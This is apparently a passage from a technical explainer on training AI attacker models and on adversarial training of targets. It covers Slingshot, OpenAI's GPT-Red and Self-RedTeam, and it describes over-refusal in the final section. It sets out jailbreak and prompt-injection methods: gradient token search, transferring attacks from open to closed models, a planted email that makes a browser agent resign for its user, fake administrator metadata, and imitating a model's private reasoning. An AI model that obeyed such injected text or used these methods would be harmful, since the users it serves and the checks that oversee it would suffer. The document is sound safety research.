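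The same argument covers longer conversations. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the attacker's probabilities and the target's, so its logarithm is a sum. The target's terms don't contain *θ*, so their gradient is zero. Nellessen and Kachman (2026) apply this in *David vs. Goliath*, where they train an attacker called Slingshot in conversations with up to three attacker messages. They mask the target's tokens and calculate gradients only on the attacker's.

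Replacing the reward with an advantage doesn't change the average gradient either, and it reduces the noise. The advantage subtracts the same number from every reward, which cancels out on average because the attacker's probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0.

### The price in queries

The estimate is right on average, but a single episode provides very little information. Suppose the toy attacker has an adjustable score for each of its three questions and picks each question with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. At the start, it asks about flags 5% of the time, that question works 90% of the time, and the attacker's overall success rate is 16%. The true gradient for the flags score is 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.16), or 0.037.

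The estimate of this gradient from a single episode is 0.95 if a question about flags succeeds, −0.05 if another question succeeds, and 0 if the attempt fails. These outcomes have probabilities of 4.5%, 11.5% and 84%, so the average estimate equals the true value, 0.037. But the standard deviation is about 0.20, more than five times the true value. The standard error is still 0.029 after 48 episodes, and reducing it to a tenth of the true value takes about 2,900 episodes. Someone who knew the target's success rate on each question could calculate the gradient without any queries.

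Real runs need many queries for the same reason. The 50 rounds in which Liu and colleagues trained their attacker, with 4 goals a round and 12 attacks on each, come to

50 × 4 × 12 = 2,400 attempts

A run of 2,400 attempts is small. If the untrained attacker succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the reward is either 0 or 1, there is a 79% chance that it would never succeed during the run and so learn nothing. Slingshot trained for 460 steps of 256 conversations each, or 117,760 conversations, about 49 times as many.

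Training is practical when the target model runs on the trainer's own hardware. Slingshot's training took about 39 hours on four A100 graphics processors. If a commercial service allowed ten conversations a minute, 2,400 attempts would take four hours and 117,760 would take more than eight days, during which the provider could notice and close the account.

### What each level of access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information. White-box access opens up the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and lets the tester train it further. For someone training an attacker, a finer ladder is more useful:

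| What the trainer can see | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Final text | A score for each reply, and a refusal that the next attempt can respond to |
| Token probabilities | A graded reward even when every sampled reply is a refusal |
| Reasoning and action traces | The point at which an attack failed |
| Activations | Signs of what the target is computing before it replies |
| Gradients | A forecast of how each change to the input would affect the reply |

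Someone with the weights can get everything in the table for the model itself, but may not have access to the system prompt, filters and monitoring that surround it in a product.

Token probabilities help most when success is rare. Suppose a target opens its reply with a certain compliant phrase once in 10,000 attempts, and rewording the attack raises this to once in 1,000. An attacker that sees only text would need thousands of queries to notice the improvement. If the interface reports the probability of any phrase the attacker specifies, one query per version is enough to see the log-probability rise from −9.2 to −6.9. However, this reward measures only the opening. A target can begin compliantly and then give a harmless answer, so the trainer still needs a scorer for complete replies.

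Traces matter more for agents, because a long task gives an attack many places to fail. While OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser is still reasoning about which injection to use, it sends a candidate to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns a trace of the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before committing to it. Pass-or-fail feedback would not distinguish an agent that never opened the malicious email from one that read it and decided to ignore it, but these failures call for different changes.

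In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and resigns on the user's behalf. OpenAI reports that the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI can see the agent's reasoning traces, which users cannot, and describes this access as an asymmetric advantage over outside attackers. The advantage seems plausible, but its size is unknown because OpenAI published no comparison with an attacker that lacked the traces.

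OpenAI gives GPT-Red a limited number of queries to the target, sometimes the target's whole run after the injection, and often token log-likelihoods. OpenAI calls this black-box access, but the log-likelihoods make it grey-box by Casper and colleagues' definitions.

One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that this kind of feedback is useful even without training. An attacker model with fixed weights either made independent attempts or could revise each attempt after seeing the result of the last, with the same number of queries in both conditions. It succeeded more often when it could revise, and the gap widened as the number of queries increased. But the tool that returned the results can also supply log-likelihoods and feedback from judge models, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of extra information.

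Attacks on language models have used activations less. Casper and colleagues cite research in which access to a game-playing agent's internals helped produce stronger adversarial policies against it. An attacker against a language model could in principle observe the target's internal state as well as its replies, or be rewarded for moving that state towards compliance. The attacker could hack this reward, since the state might change without affecting the reply.

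### What the scorer can see

The attacker and its scorer may have different levels of access. Nellessen and Kachman describe Slingshot as fully black-box, and the attacker sees only the conversation and shortened summaries of tool results. But its main reward comes from a program that checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the target made the forbidden tool call. An outsider attacking a company's real agent might be unable to check this. They can wait for the file to arrive if the goal is to send it to their own address, but if the goal is to delete a record inside the company, the only evidence may be the agent's claim to have done it.

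In one experiment by Perez and colleagues, the scorer needed the target's training data. To check whether their chatbot repeated memorised text, they searched the data for any run of 13 consecutive words from its replies. Among the replies to half a million questions, 1,709 contained such a run, and in 821 of these the run appeared only once in the data. Outsiders could find some of the source documents with a web search, but they would miss any that aren't online. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information outside-the-box access, which also covers the developer's code, documentation and internal test results.

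### Searching with gradients

Gradients allow a different kind of attack that needs no attacker model. The searcher picks a reply, usually just its opening words, and looks for an input that makes the target likely to produce it. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The searcher can use gradients to calculate how the log-probability of the chosen reply would change if each of those numbers changed slightly.

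For an attack on an image, the gradient is nearly enough. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker nudges every pixel in the direction the gradient indicates and repeats. With text, no token lies a small distance along the gradient from the current one, so the attacker has to swap in an entirely different token, and the gradient may not predict the effect of that swap well.

A one-dimensional example shows how poor the gradient's estimate can be. Suppose the score at position *e* is *e* − *e*² and the current token is at 0, where the gradient is 1. The gradient predicts that moving to 0.1 will raise the score by about 0.1, and the true increase is 0.09. But if the nearest available token is at 2, the gradient predicts an increase of 2, and the score falls by 2.

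Practical methods therefore use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. If the current token has embedding *e*<sub>*a*</sub> and a possible replacement has *e*<sub>*b*</sub>, the predicted change in the score is

(*e*<sub>*b*</sub> − *e*<sub>*a*</sub>) · ∇*L*

where *L* is the log-probability of the chosen reply and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are a million possible single swaps, and one gradient calculation gives a prediction for all of them. The searcher runs the target on a few of the most promising, keeps the best and starts again. Casper and colleagues list two alternatives, which are to replace the sampling of text with a smooth approximation, or to optimise embeddings freely and then move each one to the nearest real token.

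In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used gradient-based search to find strings that made a language model produce offensive text. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found suffixes that made chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Early in 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that attacks developed on open models with such methods were among the most effective known against GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights the companies had not released. By 2026, OpenAI was more sceptical, describing these searches as often needing white-box access and many queries, and as having difficulty transferring to new models and settings.

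Casper and colleagues also argue that a tester using only black-box methods would probably miss the unintelligible strings that gradient searches find, because neither a person nor a sampled model is likely to produce them.

With white-box access, a tester can also change the target's activations directly instead of its input tokens. Gradients work well for these latent-space attacks because activations are continuous. Casper and colleagues argue that a model which withstands them offers a stronger assurance of safety, since some failures are easier to find in activations than among inputs. Most of their evidence comes from image models. These failures are also harder to interpret, because there may be no text that would produce the same activations.

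### Practising on one target and attacking another

An attack may take only one message to use, even if finding it required gradients or 100,000 queries. An outsider can therefore develop the attack on an open model and then send it to a closed one. An attack *transfers* when it works on a model it was not developed against. Slingshot provides the most detailed recent test of transfer.

In Slingshot's threat model, the attacker has no tools and talks to an agent that does. The agent manages a simulated company's email, banking, travel or messaging, and the attacker tries to persuade it to take a forbidden action, such as handing over a customer's personal data. The attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, trained against Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from the same open family. The target was instructed to be vigilant about security in only half of the training conversations, because the attacker learned too little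 when the target always had those instructions and too narrow a skill when it never did.

Nellessen and Kachman then tested the attacker on 41 tasks that it had not trained on, with 100 attempts at each. They compared it with the same model before training, once with plain instructions that only stated the goal and once with instructions to be strategic and stealthy. These are the success rates for some of the 12 targets:

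| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, adversarial instructions | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 0.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
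| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Training raised the attacker's success rate against Gemini by about 15 percentage points, from 40.7% for the untrained attacker with plain instructions to 56.0%. Nellessen and Kachman selected the tasks because the untrained attacker failed at them against the Qwen target, so the tasks are extremely hard only against that target. The gain of about 32 points against DeepSeek is stronger evidence of transfer than the gain against Gemini.

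Against GPT-5 Nano, the trained attacker did worse than the untrained one, and the target's refusal rate rose from 62% with the adversarial instructions to 99%. Slingshot had settled on a single style of attack, a command of about 70 tokens that reads like an instruction from the system and doesn't try to persuade. An attacker with only one turn and a budget of 1,024 tokens ended up with equally short messages. This style works very well on a target that is weak against it, but a target that recognises it can refuse nearly every attempt.

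It is hard to predict which other models an attack will work on. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that models share weaknesses when their makers used similar safety training or data. Yet the 14- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, which come from the same family as the training target, resisted Slingshot much better than DeepSeek and Gemini did.

They also report that Slingshot succeeded 39.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training against prompt injection, compared with 11.5% against the original. They take this as a sign that training against one kind of attack may weaken a model against others. But the untrained attacker's plain requests succeeded 20.0% of the time against this version and 0.4% against the original, so it was already much more compliant without Slingshot's tactics. The test also didn't use the separate slot for untrusted text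 that the defence depends on.

Slingshot's training took 117,760 conversations. On the tasks it solved, the trained attacker needed an average of 1.3 attempts against its original target, compared with 52.3 for the untrained one. At 51 fewer attempts per task, the attacker would make up for the training conversations after about 2,300 tasks. This figure is rough because each average covers only the tasks that attacker solved. The training total matters much less to an outsider who trains on a local copy and then transfers the attack, since only the last few attempts go to the real target, where someone might be watching.

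OpenAI also found limits to transfer when it trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed target models and tried the attacks that had worked on one model against the other eight. Many of them failed. OpenAI takes this as a good sign, because an attacker that looks for each target's weaknesses will produce attacks that fail elsewhere. In a later test, attacks collected from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, so an attack developed on a newer model may work well on an older one that is still in service.

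### From a simulation to the live system

OpenAI used the vending machine in its office to test whether an attack developed in simulation would transfer to a real system. The machine's agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. According to OpenAI, the simulation closely mirrored the live version. GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation and settled on an attack that used made-up metadata to pose as a trusted administrator. The same approach then worked on the live agent. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result.

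OpenAI presents this as success with incomplete knowledge, since GPT-Red had a description of the system rather than full details of the model and the software around it. But few outsiders would have a faithful simulation to practise on. A criminal who wanted to attack a shop's agent would have to build a simulation from guesses, or experiment on the shop itself and risk discovery. The test shows, for one system and three goals, that an attack developed on a good copy can work on the original, but not how good the copy has to be.

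### Training compared with access

GPT-Red's lead over human red teamers comes partly from being able to practise on the target and partly from its training. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, on the prompt-injection scenarios where GPT-Red far outperformed people. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did much better when it could query the target and revise its attack, and GPT-Red did better still.

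OpenAI cautions that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than human attackers, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The comparison also leaves out gradient-guided search, so it doesn't show which of the three approaches is strongest against a given defence. The same paper cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which covers attacks that adapt to the defence, to support the point that a model trained on a limited set of attacks can remain vulnerable to an adaptive opponent. Withstanding an attacker trained on a different target is therefore an easier test for a defence than withstanding one who can query it.

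### Whether deeper access favours the defender

Perez and colleagues argued in 2022 that a developer's own red team has several advantages over outsiders. It can run as many queries as its computers allow, while outside users face rate limits. It has access to the target's gradients and activations, and it can check replies against private training data. It can also start before release and fix what it finds. Finally, it can use the target itself as the attacker model, which they expected to help because the two models then know the same things. In one test, the attacker asked for the email address of a particular news site, which the target had memorised.

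They conclude that white-box methods disproportionately help internal teams, and they encourage researchers to develop more of these methods. The argument is strongest for closed models, because when a company publishes the weights, outsiders get the same gradients as the internal team and can run unlimited queries in private.

Transfer also weakens the argument for closed models. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a model's details secret may offer limited protection, because an outsider can develop attacks on a similar model. If those attacks don't transfer directly, the outsider can still use them to train a new attacker, which is easier than starting from nothing. Slingshot's mixed results suggest that this approach can work but is unreliable. The outsider also needs only one successful attack, while the developer has to defend against all of them, and a wider choice of methods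 doesn't remove that imbalance.

An internal team has reason to worry about an unintelligible string that exposes a weakness, even if finding it takes gradients that outsiders will never have. Anybody can paste the string into a chat window, and someone may find it on another model first. A weakness that appears only when the team alters the activations is less urgent.

### How much auditors should see

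Outside auditors do red-team work with only a customer's access. According to Casper and colleagues, all the external audits of leading systems that were publicly known in early 2024 were black-box. They argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, even when the public will only ever have that same access to the system.

Casper and colleagues' main argument is about what an auditor can conclude from finding no failures. Suppose an auditor's trained attacker makes 2,400 independent attempts and none succeeds. By a standard rule of thumb, the auditor can be 95% confident that this attacker's success rate is below 3 / 2,400, or about 0.13%. But the figure applies only to the kinds of messages this attacker tends to write. An attacker with a different style might succeed every time, and no number of further attempts by the first would reveal it. An auditor who can study the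 target's internal computations has some chance of finding evidence that a failure is absent, although Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for doing this are imperfect and hard to scale.

They make several other points against black-box audits:

- A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.
- An auditor who sees only the final reply can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the message, and so can't judge what would happen if the filter failed.
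- Further training on a few harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. An auditor who isn't allowed to try this can't assess the risk from leaked weights or from a service that lets customers train the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, but only as the minimum an informative audit requires. The results reflect how the system would behave in practice because the auditor tests the system itself. The same procedure works on any system, regardless of its internals, and black-box access carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor should have more access. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

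Casper and colleagues concede that several black-box methods, including reinforcement learning and human-written attacks, are competitive with gradient-based ones when the target is a language model. But they argue that white-box methods find different kinds of failure, and that combining attacks helps people find more weaknesses than any single method does. This is a good reason for auditors to have both kinds of method, but weaker evidence that a black-box audit would miss the failures users are most likely to meet.

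The main practical objection to giving an auditor the weights is that the auditor could leak them. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. The developer can run the auditor's white-box procedures on its own servers through an interface that returns only the results. It can have auditors work on site in a secure room, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. It can also bind them by contract and law, as in financial auditing. All three have problems. For example, some results, such as the products of weights and activations, might let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to settle disputes.

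Developers have their own reasons to refuse access, since a thorough audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. Casper and colleagues note that Google, lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed without support that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. They worry that black-box audits will become the norm simply because they came first.

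Reinforcement learning suits the first of their safeguards particularly well. The policy gradient needs only a reward for each attempt, so an auditor could train an attacker against a model on the developer's servers and receive scores, or token probabilities, without handling the weights. If the target is an agent, the developer could also share the agent's reasoning traces under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would then have much the same information about the target as OpenAI's browser attacker, but would still depend on the developer to connect the attacker to the same model, filters and system prompt that the public uses.

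## Training the target against the attacker

A trained attacker produces many inputs that make the target fail, and a developer can train the target on them. Researchers call this *adversarial training*. One round may not be enough, since Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary that beat their retrained robot runner.

### From successful attacks to training data

The basic procedure has four steps:

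1. Run the attacker against the target and keep the attacks that the scorer counts as successes.
2. Pair each attack with a good response.
3. Train the target to give that response, and mix in ordinary tasks so that it doesn't get worse at them.
4. Attack the retrained target, and repeat the process with whatever now succeeds.

A good response to a request for forbidden text may be a refusal or what *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) calls a deflection, which gives the user safe information on a related subject. A refusal is usually the wrong response to a prompt injection, because the user asked for something legitimate. If the user wants a summary of their mail and one message contains a planted instruction, the response should contain only an accurate summary.

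Supervised training needs a person or another model to write the good response. In reinforcement learning, the target generates several responses and a scorer rates them, so the target can learn only from good responses that it already gives occasionally. If an attack works every time, all the responses get the same low score and the target learns nothing from a group-relative update. The strongest attacks can therefore be poor training data for a weak target.

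### Fixed attackers, alternating rounds and self-play

The simplest method trains the target against a fixed attacker or a fixed set of attacks. The target can overfit by learning to recognise those particular attacks. Similarly, an attacker trained against a fixed target can specialise in one weakness, which remains because the target doesn't change.

In alternating training, the developer trains the attacker against a frozen target, then trains the target on the resulting attacks, and repeats. *Active Attacks* works this way, retraining the target so that old attacks no longer earn reward. Each side can still overfit to the last version of its opponent. Paulus and colleagues also consider the alternation inefficient and possibly unstable.

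In self-play, the attacker and target train at the same time, each against the other's current version. Neither can overfit to a fixed opponent, but the attacker can settle on a few tactics while the target gets good at resisting only those. When the attacker changes tactics, the target may also forget how to resist the earlier ones.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, address forgetting by replaying old attacks. Their system updates attacker and target in turn and stores every attack that succeeds, with a count *s* of its successes and a count *f* of its failures. The estimated chance that the attack still works is

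(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*)

Both counts shrink by 10% each round, so older evidence matters less. The system chooses attacks to replay by Thompson sampling, so it occasionally replays attacks that have had little testing. It discards an attack only if the estimate is below 0.45 and the two counts add up to more than 2.

A new attack starts with one success and an estimate of 0.67. If it fails in the next round, the estimate falls to 0.49 and the rule keeps the attack. If it fails again one round later, the estimate falls to 0.38 and the rule drops it. Two lucky refusals in a row can therefore remove an attack that still works. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 49% chance of failing twice in a row.

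Yu and colleagues report that their target resisted unfamiliar attacks better without losing general ability. However, their formal measure of forgetting can miss some forgetting, because it compares an old attack's current success rate with its rate when the attacker first found it. If training cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 5% and the rate later climbs back to 30%, the measure shows a 30-point improvement, although the target has forgotten part of what it learned.

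OpenAI compared fixed attackers with self-play in a controlled experiment on direct prompt injections, using a smaller GPT-5 model as the target. One fixed attacker wrote attacks from instructions, and another could also query the target and refine its attacks. The target trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust on attacks held out from training. During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the target learned to resist a tactic and recovered when the attacker found another. Attackers trained against a target that never changed did well mainly against that target and were more likely to end up using only a few tactics.

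### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system that first appeared in 2025 and uses a single model as both attacker and target. As the attacker, the model receives a plain request, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. It must make a harmful request stealthier, and make a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The same model then replies to the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, the model reasons before it writes, without access to the other role's reasoning.

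A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the attacker's message is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The reward has one part for harm and one for refusal. If each part is worth one point, the defender's reward is as follows:

| Attacker's message | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer that isn't a refusal | 0 |
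| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker's reward is the defender's with the opposite sign, so this part of the game is *zero-sum*. Both roles also get smaller rewards for following the output format, and the attacker gets one for keeping the rewritten request as harmful or harmless as the original. The defender loses two points for refusing a harmless message, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. But it also earns two points less for deflecting a harmful request than for refusing it, so the reward favours blunt refusals over useful alternatives.

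Both roles share one set of weights, which has to learn from these opposite rewards. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found it important to normalise the advantages separately for each role. Sharing the weights saves memory. A typical run takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

The self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning, by one measure, than those from an attacker trained against a fixed target. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of the fixed-target attacker's output, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. Tava's attacker, by contrast, produced less varied attacks over time even while its target was learning. Several design differences might explain this, including the private reasoning and the harmless requests.

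The safety results depend heavily on the rest of the training. In this table for Qwen2.5-14B, the first three columns of figures give the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful reply in each of three jailbreak collections. The last column gives the win rate against a GPT-4 model on ordinary instructions, with another model as the judge.

| Version | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Win rate |
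|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 8.2% | 3.1% | 37.7% |
| Fixed requests, plus ordinary conversation | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversation | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 38.1% |

Self-play with private reasoning made the model much safer but much worse at following ordinary instructions. Liu, Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend the last version, which also trains on ordinary conversation. This version keeps the model useful but gives up much of the extra safety. On the DAN jailbreaks, it does no better than the version trained on fixed requests, and the same is true for the three other safety-trained models they tested. Its clearest advantage is on WildJailbreak, the collection that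 also supplied the plain requests for training.

The comparison with fixed training also favors self-play. The fixed requests were apparently the undisguised ones from WildJailbreak, and self-play added 50% more training examples. Some of its advantage may come from training on any disguised requests at all, rather than from an adaptive attacker. More varied attacks also do not guarantee a more robust target. The self-play version without private reasoning had the least varied attacks, yet its target was safer than the recommended version's on all three collections and about as useful.

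The paper's headline claim is that training improved safety by up to 95%. A reduction of that size appears on plain harmful requests, where the original models rarely failed. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate on one such test fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, failure rates fell by between 38% and 68% for the four safety-trained models. Attacks over several turns remained a serious problem. X-Teaming, an automated method, succeeded on 38 of 50 harmful goals against the original 14-billion-parameter model and on 33 after training.

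Because WildGuard supplied the training reward, the model could have learned to satisfy WildGuard without becoming safer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, and got slightly better results on most measures. Tests with separate judges also showed improvement, so at least some of the gain is real.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this game, if the two policies reach a *Nash equilibrium*, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The reward *r* is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The attacker tries to lower the average reward and the defender tries to raise it.

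The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average reward to −1. Since the attacker cannot improve on its current policy, the average must already be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so this is not an equilibrium.

The argument is valid for the idealised game, but it depends on several premises that are hard to meet.

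The theorem assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, but Liu, Jiang and colleagues say it does not guarantee that this will happen. Their runs stopped after 200 updates, and the failure rates above show that the trained models were still far from being safe on every prompt.

In the theorem, a reply is safe if the reward model gives it a score of at least 0. If the reward model incorrectly gives a dangerous answer such a score, a defender at equilibrium can give that answer. The proof also depends on refusals scoring at least 0.

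In the proof, the attacker can switch to any prompt that would expose a flaw. In practice, the attacker rewrites each request from a fixed set as a single message, and a KL penalty keeps it close to its original style. It may never try a long conversation or the kind of unintelligible string that gradient searches find. Liu, Jiang and colleagues extend the theorem to attackers under certain constraints, but the guarantee then covers only the attacks that those constraints allow.

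**One fixed reply to each prompt.** The proof treats the defender's reply to a prompt as fixed, whereas a language model draws its replies at random. Suppose safe replies to a certain prompt score 0.5 and the defender replies unsafely a third of the time. The average reward for that prompt is

(2/3 × 0.5) − (1/3 × 1) = 0

If the attacker already keeps the average reward at 0 with other prompts, it gains nothing by switching to this one. The flaw can therefore remain at equilibrium, even though one in three replies to this prompt is unsafe. When replies are random, the argument shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0.

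Using one model for both roles adds another difficulty. A Nash equilibrium is defined by changing one player's policy while the other's stays fixed, but any update to shared weights can change both. The theorem therefore can't certify a trained model, though it does explain why training both sides is sensible, since training against a fixed attacker doesn't prepare the defender for attacks that attacker never tries.

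### Rewards that are not exact opposites

Paulus and colleagues object to both the shared weights and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Training one model for both roles can also mix up the two objectives, for instance by making the attacker refuse to attack.

They object to a zero-sum reward because the attacker can win by making the target produce gibberish, which scores badly for the defender because it is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. How far this applies to Self-RedTeam depends on its labels. WildGuard would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. If the attacker's message was harmful, both sides would then get 0, which is better for the attacker than the −2 it gets for a refusal. If the message was harmless, the defender would get the maximum reward.

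Paulus and colleagues instead train two separate models and give the attacker a specific kind of failure to cause. The attacker succeeds if the target complies with a request that was originally harmful or deflects one that was originally harmless, and gibberish doesn't help in either case. A judge compares attempts in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, and an attack that changes the meaning of the original request always loses to one that preserves it. Paulus and colleagues report that the resulting target resists strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models.

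When the target is an agent, the two sides also need different rewards because an agent rewarded only for resisting prompt injections could get a perfect score by never opening an email. OpenAI therefore rewards the defender for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, and rewards the attacker for achieving its malicious goal. If the agent abandons the task without following the injection, neither side succeeds. The attacker must also leave the task possible to complete. When GPT-Red replaces a document with an image, for example, the image has to keep the facts the agent needs.

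### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red's training applies self-play to agents with tools. OpenAI builds most of the environments by converting tasks from its ordinary training, such as searching the web, reading email, calling a developer's functions or editing code. Each episode runs as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender model and a place where an outsider could plausibly have inserted text.
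2. GPT-Red receives a malicious goal and limited information, usually including the user's latest message and the original content of the place it can alter. It tests drafts on the defender and submits one attack.
3. Automatic checks give GPT-Red a reward of 0 if the attack breaks the rules.
4. The system inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. The system scores both sides and updates them.

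The rules normally let GPT-Red alter one tool result or a few unimportant files, but never the user's own instruction files. An attacker that could rewrite anything would learn attacks that no outsider could carry out. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation or similar change.

Some attacks still exploited ambiguities in the instructions or the automatic checks. For example, one target's instructions banned certain kinds of symbol, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. A target trained on that failure could learn to avoid Chinese without becoming any more secure.

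GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different strengths rewarded the attacker for finding each one's weaknesses. Early on, it told the target to ignore its previous instructions, but it later imitated the target's private reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's text as its own thinking.

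In one test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. OpenAI also compared it with a GPT-5.5 that had not been trained as an attacker, using the same set-up for both, on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stopped making progress while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Training therefore seems to have helped most where instructions alone were not enough, although ten tasks with three runs each are a small sample.

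### How well GPT-5.6 resists attack

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. The model that customers use therefore trained against an attacker that was no longer learning. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in the same way for several previous models, so the overall process resembles alternating rounds, with one round per release.

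| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain held out from training | From just over 50% to 89% |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's private reasoning | 95.9% |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red | More than 96% |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 99.95% |
| Indirect injections written by people for a public competition | 100% |

The first row is the hardest test. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with entire datasets and all the agentic coding tasks. The model's resistance extended to attacks stronger than those in training, but close to half the attacks still succeeded on the worst of these tests.

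The improvement over older models is large. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks that imitate private reasoning. But GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in more than its robustness training, so this comparison can't isolate GPT-Red's contribution. OpenAI's controlled experiment with the smaller model is better evidence that self-play itself helps.

OpenAI made all these measurements itself. Outsiders wrote the competition attacks, but OpenAI ran the test and, after human review, reclassified the only apparent success as a grading error. The attacks were also written for older models, so resisting them doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against people who could study it and adapt.

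A similar doubt applies to GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but it had been trained against older models, and GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner also beat the adversary it had trained against. A more demanding test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure its success rate.

OpenAI says that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. GPT-5.6's results on prompt injection are therefore weak evidence of its resistance to those attacks. However, OpenAI tested the models without the additional safeguards its products add, so attacks on the products should succeed less often than in these tests.

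### Over-refusal

A target can also become harder to attack by declining more requests. Researchers check for this with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest contains 250 hand-written questions that sound dangerous but aren't, and part of WildJailbreak contains harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues used both on several versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Harmful replies to disguised harmful requests | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
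|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.5% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Fixed requests | 34.5% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% | 98.5% |
| Self-play | 14.0% | 85.2% | 96.7% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversation | 21.4% | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| LLM-LAT | 13.8% | 82.4% | 0.4% |

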